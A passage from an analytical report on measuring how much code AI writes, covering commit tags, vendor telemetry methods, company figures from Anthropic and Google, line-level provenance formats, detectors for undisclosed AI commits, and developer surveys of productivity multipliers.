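Counting co-author tags gives the number of disclosed AI-assisted commits, but not their share of all AI-assisted commits, because nobody can identify the undisclosed ones. Ghaleb similarly points out that a project can require disclosure or restrict certain tools, but has to identify AI contributions before it can act on a breach.

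A low rate would not show that contributors were hiding anything. The MIP\* = RE team openly described its code as AI-generated, but left 71.6% of its commits unmarked because of how its machines were configured. Contributors may also disagree about what they need to declare. Someone who used only autocomplete might leave out the line in good faith, while a maintainer who wanted to know about any AI involvement would consider that a breach. A disclosure policy therefore needs its own attribution rule.

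Horikawa and colleagues suggest that maintainers who need to know which commits an agent wrote should require a trailer and check for it automatically before merging. If the trailer is required only for AI-assisted work, a missing one could mean either that no AI was used or that its use was not declared. A project could instead require every commit to state whether AI helped. The check would then catch missing statements, though not false ones, and analysts would no longer have to guess what a missing tag means. Horikawa and colleagues also want the makers of coding agents to record attribution in signed data that survives edits and squash merges. That would have protected the MIP\* = RE record from the inherited credentials, provided the agents attached the data wherever they ran.

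### When a tag count is a lower bound

A count of marked commits is a lower bound on AI involvement as long as every mark results from actual AI use. The faulty Copilot tags of spring 2026 break this condition. Commits do not normally record which editor produced them, so an analyst cannot remove only the affected commits. A cautious analyst would ignore all Copilot co-author tags from those weeks but still count commits authored by Copilot's own agent account.

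The count is not a lower bound on how much of the code AI composed. Suppose an analyst assigns every line of a marked commit to AI and every line of an unmarked commit to people. The error is then:

lines counted as AI − lines AI wrote = human lines in marked commits − AI lines in unmarked commits

The count overstates AI composition when the first term on the right is larger than the second, and understates it when the second is larger. In the MIP\* = RE project, people wrote none of the formal proof code, so the first term was zero for that code and the count could only be too low. The count would be too high for a team that writes most of its code by hand in an editor that tags every completion.

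In the invented codebase, giving the agent its own account leaves 80 human lines in marked commits, all in B, and 40 AI lines in an unmarked commit, C. The count therefore assigns 120 of the 1,000 lines to the wrong party. Because these mistakes partly cancel, it overstates the AI total by only 40 lines, giving an AI share of 88% instead of the true 84%.

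## Tool telemetry and the share of merged code

A coding tool can log each edit as it happens, so telemetry does not depend on what ends up in the commit message. For example, turning off Cursor's co-author tag does not affect Cursor's usage statistics, according to its *Usage Analytics*. But an edit log covers everything the tool wrote, including code that somebody later deleted. To calculate the tool's share of merged code from the log, a company has to match the logged text to merged lines and then choose a total to divide by.

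### How Claude Code's metrics work

Anthropic has published the method behind Claude Code's contribution metrics, a dashboard for organisations that use the agent. When somebody merges a pull request, the system extracts the lines that the pull request added. It then looks for Claude Code sessions that edited the same files between 21 days before the merge and two days after, and compares the added lines with what Claude wrote in those sessions.

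Before the comparison, the system trims spaces, standardises quotation marks and converts everything to lower case, so lines that differ only in indentation still match. It skips files that programs usually generate, such as build output and lock files (lists of the exact package versions a project uses). It counts only "effective" lines, which have more than three characters and are not just brackets or trivial punctuation.

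Suppose that, in the warm-up example, ten of the agent's 65 merged lines and two of the researcher's 15 are blank or contain only a bracket. The system would then credit Claude with 55 of 68 lines, or 81%, the same share as before.

Human edits can have a larger effect. Anthropic does not credit Claude with code that developers have substantially rewritten, defined as a difference of more than 20%. It does not specify in the documentation whether this threshold applies to a line, a block or a whole file. The researcher rewrote 15 of the agent's 80 lines, or 19%. If the threshold applies to the change as a whole, rewriting two more lines would bring the difference to 21%, and Claude would get no credit for the 63 lines left unchanged.

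The percentage at the top of the dashboard uses a much looser rule. It is the share of merged pull requests that contain at least one line written with Claude Code, so a team would score 100% if its agent wrote one line in each of them. The dashboard shows line counts separately.

Anthropic calls these metrics deliberately conservative because they include only code that Claude Code very probably helped to write. They also leave out work done through Anthropic's developer platform or third-party integrations. However, Anthropic describes the matching only as "multiple strategies" and gives no error rates, so outsiders cannot tell how often the system credits Claude with a common line, such as `return None`, that a person typed independently.

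### What Cursor and Copilot record

Cursor stores a signature of every line its AI suggests and compares these signatures with the lines in the same author's later commits. The comparison runs on the developer's machine, so code written on one computer and committed from another can go unrecognised. Cursor puts any line it cannot match into a category called "Other".

Cursor's *AI Code Tracking API* shows that the count of non-AI lines is also just a remainder:

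non-AI lines = max(0, total lines − lines matched to Cursor's AI)

A sample record has 120 added lines, of which 50 came from autocomplete and 40 from the agent, leaving 30 counted as non-AI. Those 30 could include lines that a person typed, lines from another company's agent, and lines from Cursor's agent that the matching missed, so reporting them as human-written would be a mistake.

GitHub's code generation dashboard for Copilot counts lines added or deleted in the editor, whether or not anyone commits them. GitHub explains that edits by Copilot's agent count as added lines but not as suggested lines, because the user never accepts them one by one. Dividing added lines by suggested lines therefore no longer gives an acceptance rate. If a developer accepts 30 of 100 suggested lines and the agent writes another 500, the result is 530%.

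Changes to the software can also look like changes in behaviour. Copilot's command-line tool always reported zero suggested lines until GitHub made a correction, which *Improved accuracy and coverage in Copilot usage metrics reports* (2026) announced in July. Newer versions also stopped counting the same edit twice. Cursor has revised past figures. A reply in the forum thread *Dashboard AI Share of Committed Code metrics changed* explained that Cursor had refined its calculation, so the share for the same period could now look different.

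### Accepted lines and surviving lines

Many dashboards also show how many lines users accepted. With autocomplete, accepting a suggestion meant somebody had at least looked at it. An agent may write, test and rewrite code for an hour before anyone looks. barazany.dev's *How We Measured 65% AI-Written Code (And Why Lines Don't Matter)* (2026) points out that all of those lines automatically count as accepted. If the developer then rejects the whole approach, the count stays the same.

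Claude Code's count of accepted lines likewise excludes rejected suggestions but does not subtract lines that are later deleted. An agent that rewrites the same function three times adds to the accepted total each time, although at most one version survives. If accepted lines reached commits at the 59.4% rate in Baumann and colleagues' sessions, only 594 of every 1,000 would be committed, and the count would overstate the agent's committed output by 68%.

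### Where matching breaks

Matching can fail in several ways, most of which make the AI share too low.

| What happens | Why the count goes wrong | Likely effect on AI share |
|---|---|---|
| A formatter splits or joins the agent's lines | The merged text no longer resembles the log | Too low |
| Somebody renames a file after the agent edits it | A search by file name can miss the session | Too low |
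| A person edits the agent's lines | The match fails, or it succeeds and hides the edit | Either direction |
| A person pastes code from a chat window | The coding tool has no record of writing it | Too low |
| Two AI tools work on one change | Each tool counts the other's lines as non-AI | Too low |
| The change includes generated or third-party files | The total includes lines that neither the developer nor the agent composed | Too low |

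Cursor warns that automatic formatting can invalidate its signatures. Claude Code cleans up spaces and quotation marks, which avoids the simplest mismatches, but a formatter that breaks one long line into three may still prevent a match. Adding the counts from two tools can instead overstate the total, because both tools might count a line that one agent wrote and the other changed slightly.

An agent can also get credit for a person's work. Suppose the researcher types 15 lines and, before committing them, asks the agent to reorganise the file. The agent outputs the whole file again, including her 15 lines, so a system that compares only text could attribute those lines to AI.

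Vendored code, which is third-party code copied into a project, mainly adds to the total number of merged lines. If AI wrote 800 of 1,000 merged lines and somebody then merges a 1,000-line library, the AI share falls from 80% to 40%. Claude Code's metrics exclude some common folders for such code, but a library copied elsewhere could still count.

Script-generated code is harder to classify. In one of the projects with padded line counts in *Is This Code Mine?*, the agent proposed and wrote a script that generated thousands of unused functions. The script and its output made up 136,991 of the project's 137,733 lines. A log of the agent's direct edits would contain the script but not the functions, so the agent's share could be 99.5% or far lower, depending on whether the tool attributes the script's output to the agent.

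### Anthropic's figure of more than 80%

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* states that Claude authored more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase as of May 2026. The share was in the low single digits before Claude Code launched as a research preview in February 2025.

A note to the essay defines the 80% figure as the share of lines merged to production that Anthropic can attribute to Claude. According to the note, company leaders' higher estimate of 90% or more includes scripts and experimental code. Anthropic considers the 80% figure conservative because its attribution system has gaps and because some of the remaining lines were auto-generated rather than written by people.

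The gaps leave some of Claude's lines out of the numerator. Auto-generated code is counted in the denominator, and whether it should be depends on how the share is defined. If Claude wrote 800 of 1,000 merged lines, a build tool generated 100, and people wrote the other 100, Claude's share is 80% of all lines but 89% of the lines written by Claude or a person. JetBrains, which makes code editors, calculates its own metric the second way, dividing AI-generated lines by the sum of AI-generated and human-authored lines.

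Another figure in the essay supports the view that people typed much less than the remaining 20%. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. If Claude wrote exactly 80% of it, the rest would be 8 × 0.2 = 1.6 times the engineer's 2024 output. Engineers with a capable agent are unlikely to be typing 60% more code than before, so much of the remainder is probably auto-generated or written by Claude and missed by the attribution system. This check is rough because it applies a company-wide share to a typical engineer, and the remainder would equal the 2024 output if Claude's share were 87.5%.

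The note does not explain how Anthropic matches lines to Claude, whether it uses the same method as its customers' dashboard, how much a person can edit a line before Claude loses credit for it, which repositories count as production, or how large the gaps are. The essay includes no test of the system on code whose author is known. Anthropic gives two reasons for calling the figure conservative, but both concern errors that make it too low. Readers therefore cannot judge whether errors in the other direction, such as crediting Claude with lines that people wrote or rewrote, are small.

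The word "authored" is also stronger than the wording Anthropic has used elsewhere. Anthropic's *Understand Claude Code's impact with contribution metrics* put the share of code written "with Claude Code assistance" at 70–90% across teams. That phrase could cover a change to which Claude contributed only a few lines.

### Half of the code or nine tenths

A dispute in 2025 showed how much AI's reported share of code depends on the total used. In March, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. He later told an interviewer that this was "absolutely true" within Anthropic, then added that it applied to many teams but not uniformly.

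Ryan Greenblatt disagreed in *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, published by Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation. He estimated that AI wrote about 50% of merged lines across the company and around 90% on a minority of teams. He thought the share was probably closer to 90% than to 50% if the count included all code that was at all useful, such as single-use scripts. He based these estimates on public statements and private conversations with Anthropic employees, not on telemetry.

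The two percentages are compatible only if there was a lot of unmerged code. Assume that AI wrote half of the merged lines and every line of the unmerged scripts, and let r be the number of script lines for each merged line. The overall share is then

AI share = (0.5 + r) ÷ (1 + r)

The share reaches 90% when r is 4, meaning four lines of useful throwaway code for every merged line. A share of 70%, halfway between Greenblatt's two numbers, needs only two thirds of a line. If people wrote some of the scripts, both ratios would have to be higher. By May 2026 the choice mattered less, because AI already wrote 80% of merged lines, and one script line per merged line would raise the share to 90%.

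Greenblatt considered merged lines closer to what most people mean by a software engineer's output. In research, however, that total leaves out a lot, since a script that runs one experiment and is never merged may produce the main result. Counting such scripts is also a problem, because agents can produce many of them with almost no effort and few organisations keep them all. Greenblatt asked Anthropic to publish the number in a more official document and state precisely what it includes. The note in the 2026 essay partly meets that request by separating merged code from scripts.

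### The definition behind Google's percentage

Google's figure of 75% comes with even less explanation. Singh's *75% of all new code at Google is AI-generated, Sundar Pichai says* quotes a passage from Pichai's post that gives neither a unit nor a method. The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by* reports earlier figures of 25% in October 2024 and 50% in autumn 2025.

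Google's engineers have published definitions for a narrower measure, the share of characters that come from AI code completion. Chandra and Tabachnyk (2024), in *AI in software engineering at Google*, reported a share of 50% using this formula:

share without pasted text = accepted AI characters ÷ (typed characters + accepted AI characters)

In *Achieving Productivity Gains with AI-based IDE features*, Tabachnyk, Shu and colleagues (2026) add pasted text to the denominator, except for whole files and pastes of 1,000 characters or more. Over four weeks in March 2025, AI's share was 28.7% with pasted text and 70.6% without. So of every 100 characters counted, about 29 came from AI, 12 from typing and 59 from pasting. Some of the pasted text could have come from a chatbot, but the formula counts none of it as AI-written.

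The 28.7% is close to the roughly 30% that Google reported for 2025, according to *Today, 75% Of All New Code At Google Is Now AI-Generated* (Kanchwala, 2026). Google's percentage may therefore have included pasted text in its total, although Tabachnyk and colleagues do not connect the two figures. Google is unlikely to have used the 2024 formula, which gave 50% in June 2024, because the company reported 25% four months later.

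Neither formula clearly covers agents, which can edit files without anyone accepting a suggestion in an editor. Google may have extended its measure as it adopted agents. If it did, part of the rise from 30% to 75% could come from that change, and the published figures do not show how much.

### Line-level provenance records

Much of this uncertainty would disappear if tools recorded who wrote each line as it was written. Cursor's *Agent Trace* (2026) proposes a common format for such records. Each record names a file and a range of lines, and labels the contributor as human, AI, mixed or unknown. It can also include the codebase version, the AI model and a link to the conversation that produced the code.

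To find out who wrote a line, an analyst first uses Git's blame command to find the last commit that changed it, then opens the record for that commit and looks for the range that contains the line.

A record can also contain a hash, a short code calculated from the text, which helps to find lines that have moved. But a hash normally changes if even one character changes, so it is little help after somebody renames a variable. The "mixed" label has no field for how much each party contributed. The format does not specify where to store the records or what should happen to them when branches merge, and it is a draft that may still change.

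Git AI, an open-source extension to Git, records which lines of code were written by AI. Each time a supported agent uses a tool to edit files, Git AI compares the files with their previous state and marks the new lines as AI-written. It marks changes made between the agent's edits as human. When the developer commits, Git AI combines these marks into a Git note, which is text attached to a commit without altering it. In one example, the note assigns lines 1–8 and 10–21 of a file to one session, and lines 9 and 22–30 to another.

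To avoid losing information in a squash merge, the extension also combines the notes from the original commits and attaches the result to the new one, so the agent and the researcher would each keep credit for their own lines. Git AI lists some gaps, including Git's command for moving or renaming files. Merges made through a hosting site's web interface need separate treatment because they do not happen on the developer's machine.

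The design causes other losses. Code pasted from a chatbot between the agent's edits would probably count as human, since no supported agent wrote it. The notes link to session transcripts stored outside Git. If a transcript is deleted, the notes still show which session produced a line, but the record of what the user asked for is gone. Outside researchers may also overlook the notes because, according to Git AI's older documentation, GitHub does not display them on its website.

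Companies that make coding agents control both projects. Cursor proposed Agent Trace, and Git AI is now part of OpenAI. An open format lets outsiders check what a record contains, but they still depend on the tools to record accurately.

### Matching commits to sessions

Analysts without line-level records can instead use the two-hour test from *Is This Code Mine?*, which checks for a recorded session near each commit. Of the 795 agent-attributed commits in the 18 student projects, only 48% passed, even though the course required students to save every session. Three teams saved no sessions and four saved only one. The students exported the sessions themselves, so more commits should pass with automatic telemetry.

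The other 52% may still be labelled correctly. A student may have forgotten to export the session, or committed the code the next morning. A match is also weak evidence, because the test compares times and not text. If a student used an agent at seven and committed handwritten code at eight, the commit would pass. Claude Code's metrics can use a much longer window of 21 days because they also require the file and the text to match.

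Matching by time also relies on accurate commit dates, which the person submitting the code can change. One student team replaced its original history of 39 commits with a new one of 75, in which some specifications were dated before the repository existed. The researchers found the replacement in GitHub's activity log, which is separate from the rewritten history.

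## Detecting AI-written commits that carry no tag

When a commit has no tag and no surviving session log, its code and the wording of its message can still contain evidence of who wrote it. Detectors use this evidence to estimate the probability that an agent made the commit. Horikawa and colleagues tested several detectors using 7,837,946 commits from 1,226 repositories.

### How a detector is built

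A detector learns from commits already labeled as an agent's or a person's. Horikawa and colleagues used the labels from their search for agents' accounts and tags. Their commits come from three 15-month periods. The first two ended before coding agents were common, which let the researchers also see how human commits had changed. The main tests used 2,704,768 commits from the last period, June 2025 to August 2026.

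The researchers then removed the tags so that a detector could not simply use them to reproduce the labels. They deleted lines that credited an agent or linked to its website, and replaced any remaining tool names with a placeholder.

Next, they turned each commit into numbers in two ways. The first was a set of measurements, such as message length, number of files changed and code indentation. After dropping some that largely duplicated others, they used the remaining 32 to train XGBoost, a program that combines many small decision trees, to separate agent commits from human ones. The second was TF-IDF, which counts the words in a commit and gives more weight to those that are rare in other commits.

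Each detector was tested only on repositories absent from its training data. Otherwise it could score well by recognising projects that use agents heavily, without learning anything about agents.

The detector gives each commit a score, and someone has to choose a threshold above which a commit counts as an agent's. The researchers chose the threshold with the best F1 score on a separate set of commits. F1 combines precision, the fraction of flagged commits that really are an agent's, with recall, which is another name for sensitivity:

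F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

ROC AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen agent commit scores higher than a randomly chosen human one, so it doesn't depend on a threshold. Random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

| Detector | ROC AUC | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost, 32 measurements | 0.792 | 0.184 | 0.473 |
| TF-IDF, message and code changes | 0.859 | 0.332 | 0.497 |
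| TF-IDF, message only | 0.859 | 0.320 | 0.534 |
| TF-IDF, code changes only | 0.716 | 0.146 | 0.388 |

The most precise detector found half of the agent commits, but two thirds of the commits it flagged were labeled as human. A stricter threshold had limited benefit. Of the 1% of commits that XGBoost scored highest, 31.6% were written by agents, and these made up 5.3% of all agent commits.

On a sample of 4,000 commits, OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol, a large general-purpose model, reached an AUC of 0.802 after seeing 16 labelled examples. XGBoost reached 0.783 on the same commits, and the difference was not statistically significant.

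### Why precision depends on the AI share

Precision is low partly because agents made only 5.9% of the commits. A detector's correct flags are the AI-produced commits multiplied by its sensitivity, and its wrong flags are the human-produced commits multiplied by one minus its specificity. Precision is the correct flags divided by all flags:

precision = (sensitivity × AI share) ÷ [sensitivity × AI share + (1 − specificity) × (1 − AI share)]

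If agents write 5.9% of commits, 10,000 commits include 590 by agents and 9,410 by people. The most precise detector has a recall of 0.497, so it flags 293 of the agents' commits. Its precision is 0.332, so it flags 293 ÷ 0.332 = 883 commits in total. The other 590 are by people, so the detector wrongly flags 6.3% of human commits, a specificity of 93.7%. Wrong flags still outnumber correct ones by two to one, because there are 16 human commits for every agent commit.

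The same error rates would give very different results in other codebases.

| AI share of commits | Precision | Share of unflagged commits that are agents' |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 7% | 0.5% |
| 5.9% | 33% | 3% |
| 20% | 66% | 12% |
| 50% | 89% | 35% |
| 80% | 97% | 68% |

If AI made 80% of the commits, 97% of flagged commits would be AI-written, but labeling every commit as AI-written would already be right 80% of the time. Two thirds of the unflagged commits would also be AI-written, so someone looking for the remaining human-written code could not rely on this detector.

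Horikawa and colleagues trained XGBoost on commits from June 2025 and never updated it. Its precision for Claude Code rose from 2.8% to 32.0% as the agent's share of the test commits grew from 0.3% to 10.8%. The detector had not improved, since with unchanged error rates the larger share alone would have raised precision to roughly 50–60%. It found at most 9.1% of Claude Code's commits in any later month.

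### Message length and change size

Most of the signal comes from the commit message. In a typical repository, the median Claude Code message has 73 words and the median human message has 10. When Horikawa and colleagues removed the measurements of the message, XGBoost's AUC fell from 0.792 to 0.645, while removing any other group of measurements hardly changed it. A detector that used only three counts (words in the message, lines changed and files changed) reached an AUC of 0.789.

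The researchers also compared agent and human commits of similar size from the same repository, programming language and month. XGBoost's AUC for Claude Code fell from 0.786 to 0.543, barely better than guessing, while its AUC for Copilot fell from 0.824 to 0.692. Using only the code changes, TF-IDF reached 0.533 for Claude Code and 0.545 for Copilot.

These detectors therefore mostly identify who described the change. If the researcher in the warm-up example commits her agent's code with a short message of her own, a detector will probably miss it. If she writes the code herself and asks Copilot for a long message, the detector may flag her work as an agent's.

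Human commit messages have grown longer since 2020. An XGBoost classifier separated agents' commits from human commits with an AUC of 0.841 when the human commits were from 2023 and 2024, but 0.792 when they were from the same period as the agents' commits. Testing a detector against older human commits will therefore overstate how well it works on current ones.

### New agents and changing habits

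A detector in use will encounter agents that were not in its training data. Horikawa and colleagues simulated this by leaving out one agent at a time, along with every repository where it appeared. When they left out Claude Code, TF-IDF's AUC for that agent was 0.524. XGBoost's was 0.702, but with a threshold chosen for the other agents, it found only 0.5% of Claude Code's commits. For Copilot, the AUCs were 0.630 and 0.706. XGBoost reached at least 0.893 for Cursor, Devin and Jules, but these three had only about 1,500 test commits combined.

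Familiar agents can also become harder to detect. Without any updates, the detector trained on June 2025 data had an AUC for Copilot of 0.83 in July 2025, 0.61 in May 2026 and 0.78 in August 2026. This variation may be due to changes in the text that Copilot's workflow adds to commit messages. The proportion of its messages containing an "Initial plan" line fell from 26.3% to 8.8% between February and April 2026 and later recovered. Anyone using the detector to track Copilot could have mistaken a change in wording for a drop in AI use.

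Retraining with added data up to July 2026 raised XGBoost's AUC for Claude Code in August from 0.705 to 0.752, and TF-IDF's from 0.631 to 0.801. Neither detector clearly improved for Copilot.

### Telling known agents apart

Ghaleb's *Fingerprinting AI Coding Agents on GitHub* reports an F1 score of 97.2% across 33,580 pull requests, which doesn't contradict a precision of 33% because its classifier had an easier task. Each pull request came from one of five known agents, and the classifier only had to identify which one. It had no human category, so it would have attributed any human pull request to an agent, and its precision as an AI detector would have been only 5.9% if agents had made 5.9% of the pull requests.

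The 97.2% average also gives more weight to common agents. Codex produced 64.9% of the pull requests, and the classifier identified them almost perfectly. It found only 57% of Claude Code's pull requests, with an F1 of 0.67. Giving the five agents equal weight would lower the average to about 89%.

Tags may have contributed to the result too. The classifier's most influential measurement was the proportion of commit messages with more than one line, and Ghaleb (2026) later found in *AgenTag* that tags often supply the extra lines. Removing tags and similar markers lowered the proportion from 84% to 28% for Devin and from 55% to 2% for Copilot. XGBoost still reached an F1 of 0.954 without the markers, so the agents do have distinct habits.

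*AgenTag* also tests whether a program can recognise pull requests from an agent that was not in its training data. A neural network learns to represent each pull request as a point, with those by the same agent close together. A pull request far from every known group probably comes from an unknown agent. Ghaleb left out each of the five agents in turn, and the average AUC for separating its pull requests from those of the other four was 0.837. The 0.524 for Claude Code comes from a different test, which compared an unfamiliar agent's commits with people's.

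Text was again far more useful than code. On a sample more evenly balanced across agents, descriptions and commit messages identified the agent with an F1 of 0.890, compared with 0.589 for code. Adding code to all the other evidence did not help. Ghaleb tried four ways of representing the code, and all did poorly. Earlier research on identifying human programmers, by contrast, had found coding style to be the main clue.

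*AgenTag* also separated AI pull requests from human ones, with an F1 of 0.89 on equal numbers of each. If sensitivity and specificity were both 0.89, the formula gives a precision of 34% at an AI share of 5.9%, almost the same as Horikawa and colleagues' best result. In a stricter test that used only the text of pull requests, from repositories outside the training data, F1 fell to 0.81. If sensitivity and specificity were both 0.81, precision would be 21% at the same AI share.

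### Circular labels

Studies that take their labels from tags are partly circular. They label an agent's untagged commits as human, although these are the commits a detector is supposed to find. The detector is therefore trained to classify these commits as human, and in testing it is marked wrong for flagging them.

*Recovering True Classifier Performance in Positive-Unlabeled Learning (2017)* gives a correction for the effect on AUC:

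true AUC = (measured AUC − α/2) ÷ (1 − α)

Here α is the fraction of the human-labelled commits that agents really made. With probability α, the test compares two agent commits, and the detector ranks the tagged one higher only half the time. If α is 5%, correcting for this raises the measured 0.859 to 0.878. The formula assumes that the untagged agent commits resemble the tagged ones.

The effect on precision can be much larger. In the example of 10,000 commits, an α of 5% means that agents made about 470 of the 9,410 commits labelled human. If these resemble tagged agent commits, the detector flags about 234 of them, and its true precision is (293 + 234) ÷ 883 = 60%, not 33%. If the detector misses all 470, precision stays at 33%, but true recall falls from 50% to 28%.

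Some undisclosed AI commits probably look human. The labelling rules cannot identify Codex, whose commit messages have a median length of only 35 characters in Ghaleb's data. Developers who remove tags may also rewrite the rest of the message. Horikawa and colleagues say the direction of the bias is unknown, and that detecting commits whose tags researchers have hidden differs from detecting undisclosed agent use.

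Ghaleb used a detector to look for mislabelled pull requests in AIDev's human class, and it rated 10.5% of that class as more likely written by an agent than by a person. Ghaleb treats this figure as an upper bound because the detector was trained on the same doubtful labels. But the detector would miss agent work that looks human, so the true share could be higher. The scores did help identify mislabelled pull requests. Those with explicit agent identifiers, which the detector did not have access to, made up 5.0% of the human class but 39.1% of the pull requests in it that scored above 0.9.

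Training a detector on code of known origin avoids the circularity. In *Who is using AI to code?*, Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2025) took most of their human examples from Python functions written in 2018, before capable AI coding tools existed. To create the AI examples, they used one language model to describe each function in English and another to write a new function from the description. Their detector reached an AUC of 0.964 on held-out examples. They applied it to GitHub and estimated that AI wrote 30.1% of Python functions by US contributors in December 2024.

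The labels are more reliable, but the AI examples are artificial. Agents often edit existing code, whereas the second model wrote each function from a description. The high AUC may therefore not carry over to ordinary commits.

### Commits that a person and an AI both wrote

Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026) show in *From Tokens to Files* that detection becomes much harder when AI edits a person's code. The strongest existing detector they trained for comparison had AUCs of 0.945 to 0.963 on files that AI wrote from scratch. These fell to 0.647 and 0.565 on two sets of files in which AI had changed or filled in parts of human code. A single score for a file averages a short AI passage with the human code around it. The passage is also harder to recognise because the model copied the names and layout of the surrounding code.

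Scoring each line separately could show how much of the code AI wrote, but current detectors are not accurate enough. *HybridCodeAuthorship* (Patterson, Wang and Faulkner, 2026) built 10,488 test files by having language models replace parts of human-written Python files. The better of two detectors had a top F1 of 0.56 for single lines and 0.48 for blocks of consecutive lines by the same author. Xu and colleagues later reached an F1 of 0.625 for single lines, but with an AUC of only 0.589.

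Xu and colleagues also ran their detector on 19,445 files from repositories created before 2022, which they treated as human-written. The detector wrongly flagged fewer than 1% of the files as AI-written, but 17.33% of the lines.

Another option is a separate category for mixed work. *AICD Bench (2026)* includes a task of classifying code as human, AI, hybrid, or adversarial (written by a model trained to imitate people). But a file counts as hybrid whether AI wrote one line of it or all but one.

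A detector can at best reproduce the attribution rule behind its training labels. Xu and colleagues' detector looks for any AI involvement, because they label a file as AI-involved if AI wrote any part of it. Horikawa and colleagues' detectors are trained on tags, which cover whole commits. In the invented codebase, they would learn to treat all of commit B as an agent's, including the 80 lines a person rewrote. The score only ranks how closely a commit resembles tagged ones, so a score of 0.6 for B would not mean that AI wrote 60% of it. D would get the same score whether a person chose it from eight versions or the agent wrote only one, because the message and the code would be identical.

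## Researchers' reports of their own AI use

Surveys can collect information about AI use that no detector can recover. A researcher knows if she picked one of an agent's eight versions of a change, and she may remember whose idea the change was and how closely she read it. But most published surveys have asked people to sum up weeks of work in one percentage or multiplier.

### Three different questions

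Reports on AI use often treat the following questions as one, although each requires a different kind of estimate.

| Question | What the respondent has to do |
|---|---|
| What share of my code did AI write? | Recall what she merged and who composed each part, including later edits |
| What share of my work did I delegate? | Recall her tasks, decide what counts as one task, and count those she handed over |
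| How much more do I produce with AI? | Imagine the same period without AI, including which tasks she would have chosen and how long they would have taken |

Suppose a researcher has ten tasks in a 40-hour week. She hands five coding tasks to an agent and spends 10 hours directing and checking it. Those five would have taken her 30 hours by hand. She does the other five without AI in 30 hours. The agent writes 90% of the code she merges. She could truthfully report that AI wrote 90% of her code, that she delegated 50% of her work, and that AI let her produce 1.5 times as much, since she finished 60 hours of work in 40.

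Someone could in principle check the 90% and the 50% against records of the week, but not the 1.5, which compares that week with a hypothetical one without AI.

### DX's survey of over 400 companies

DX, a company that studies developer productivity, asks developers how much of their code AI wrote. Its *AI-authored code has nearly doubled, but so has PR size* (2026) gives a preliminary average of 51.9% for April to June 2026, based on more than 400 companies, up from 27.4% in the first quarter.

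DX counts code that AI generated "without major human rewrites", so each developer has to decide what is major. In commit B of the invented codebase, a person rewrote 80 of an agent's 200 lines. One developer might count all 200 lines as AI-authored, another might count only the 120 unchanged lines, and a third might count none.

The result is also an average of people's answers, which can differ from the share of lines AI wrote. Suppose one developer merges 900 lines, 90% of them written by AI, and a colleague merges 100 lines, 10% of them written by AI. Their answers average 50%, but AI wrote 82% of the lines.

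DX asked developers about authorship, but it interprets the figure as the proportion of coding work they delegate to AI. It assumes that they answer based on how often they ask AI to do something, not how much code it returns.

DX warns that developers may understate AI's share by leaving out work by fully autonomous agents, or exaggerate it if they think their employer treats AI use as a sign of good performance. DX lists company mandates to use AI among the causes of the recent rise. A mandate can increase both actual use and the pressure to report it, so the 24-point jump in one quarter may partly reflect that pressure.

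### Anthropic's surveys of its own staff

In 2025, Anthropic surveyed its engineers and researchers, a sample of 132 people according to the AI evaluation organisation METR (2026). Respondents said that they used Claude in 60% of their work and that it made them 50% more productive. The *Claude at Work Survey* asked how Claude affected the time they spent on each kind of task, with answers from "significant decrease" to "significant increase". A separate question covered output volume, with lines of code and documents written as examples. Respondents reported slightly less time on each kind of task but considerably more output.

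Anthropic also found that 27% of the work done with Claude was tasks that nobody would otherwise have done, such as building nice-to-have dashboards. If the 27% and the 60% use the same measure of work, these extra tasks made up about 16% (0.27 × 0.6) of everything respondents did. They count fully towards output volume, regardless of their importance.

In March 2026, Anthropic polled 130 employees from its research teams about Claude Mythos Preview, its most capable model at the time. The median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much as they would have without any AI, on projects they would have worked on anyway. Anthropic ran the poll on Slack, asked about the previous week, and told people that a quick estimate was enough.

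They chose from eight options ranging from 1x to 20x or more, with none between 3x and 5x. The median could be exactly 4x only if half of the 130 chose 3x or less and the other half chose 5x or more. Anthropic instead describes the 4x as a geometric mean (an average found by multiplying the answers together and taking a root) in its system card for the model, a report on the model's capabilities and risks, and says the answers varied widely.

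Anthropic believes the true gain was somewhat lower. Many respondents may not have thought carefully about the definition or possible biases, and METR's research had shown that developers can overestimate how much AI helps them. Anthropic still finds it plausible that many of its technical staff do their core work several times faster than they could without AI.

Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* estimates a much smaller effect, about 1.55x, in what it calls serial labour acceleration. This means Anthropic would do equally well without any AI assistance if its employees did everything, including meetings and thinking, 1.55 times as fast. Redwood Research has low confidence in the number, which is a judgement and not a measurement. It also criticises Anthropic for publishing the 4x figure without making its meaning clear.

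### Converting a multiplier into a share

A multiplier can be turned into a share of output. If somebody produces m units in the time that one unit would have taken without AI, the one unit would have existed anyway, and the formula credits AI with the rest:

AI's share of output = (m − 1) ÷ m = 1 − 1/m

A multiplier of 4x gives AI a 75% share, and 1.55x gives it 35%. The formula is most sensitive when the multiplier is low. Raising an estimate from 1.25x to 1.55x adds 15 points to AI's share, while raising it from 4x to 5x adds five.

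The 75% and the 35% estimate different quantities. Anthropic asked individuals how much more they produced on their core projects, whereas Redwood Research estimated how much faster the company's whole staff would have to work to make up for losing AI. Both could be roughly right. If AI makes half of a company's work four times faster and leaves the other half unchanged, the work takes 0.5 + 0.5/4 = 62.5% of the original time, an overall speedup of 1.6x.

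Neither percentage is a share of authorship. Under the formula, AI's share includes everything that would not have existed without it, but much of that output would not have existed without the researcher either. If the agent produces nothing unless she directs it, her share by the same test is 100%, and the two shares add up to more than the whole. Running the formula backwards would convert Anthropic's figure of 80% of merged lines to a multiplier of 5x, but a line count does not measure how long the work would have taken by hand.

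Averaging causes a further problem when answers vary widely. Suppose half of a team gets no benefit from AI and the other half produces 16 times as much with it. The geometric mean is 4x, which converts to a share of 75%. But the team now produces 17 units for every two it would have produced without AI, so the correct share is 88%.

### Speed and value

Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers about AI's effect on their speed (how much longer their tasks would have taken without it) and value (how much more useful work they delivered with it). The median for speed was 3x, and three differently worded questions about value had medians between 1.4x and 2x. The formula would credit AI with 67% of output based on the speed median and 29–50% based on the value medians.

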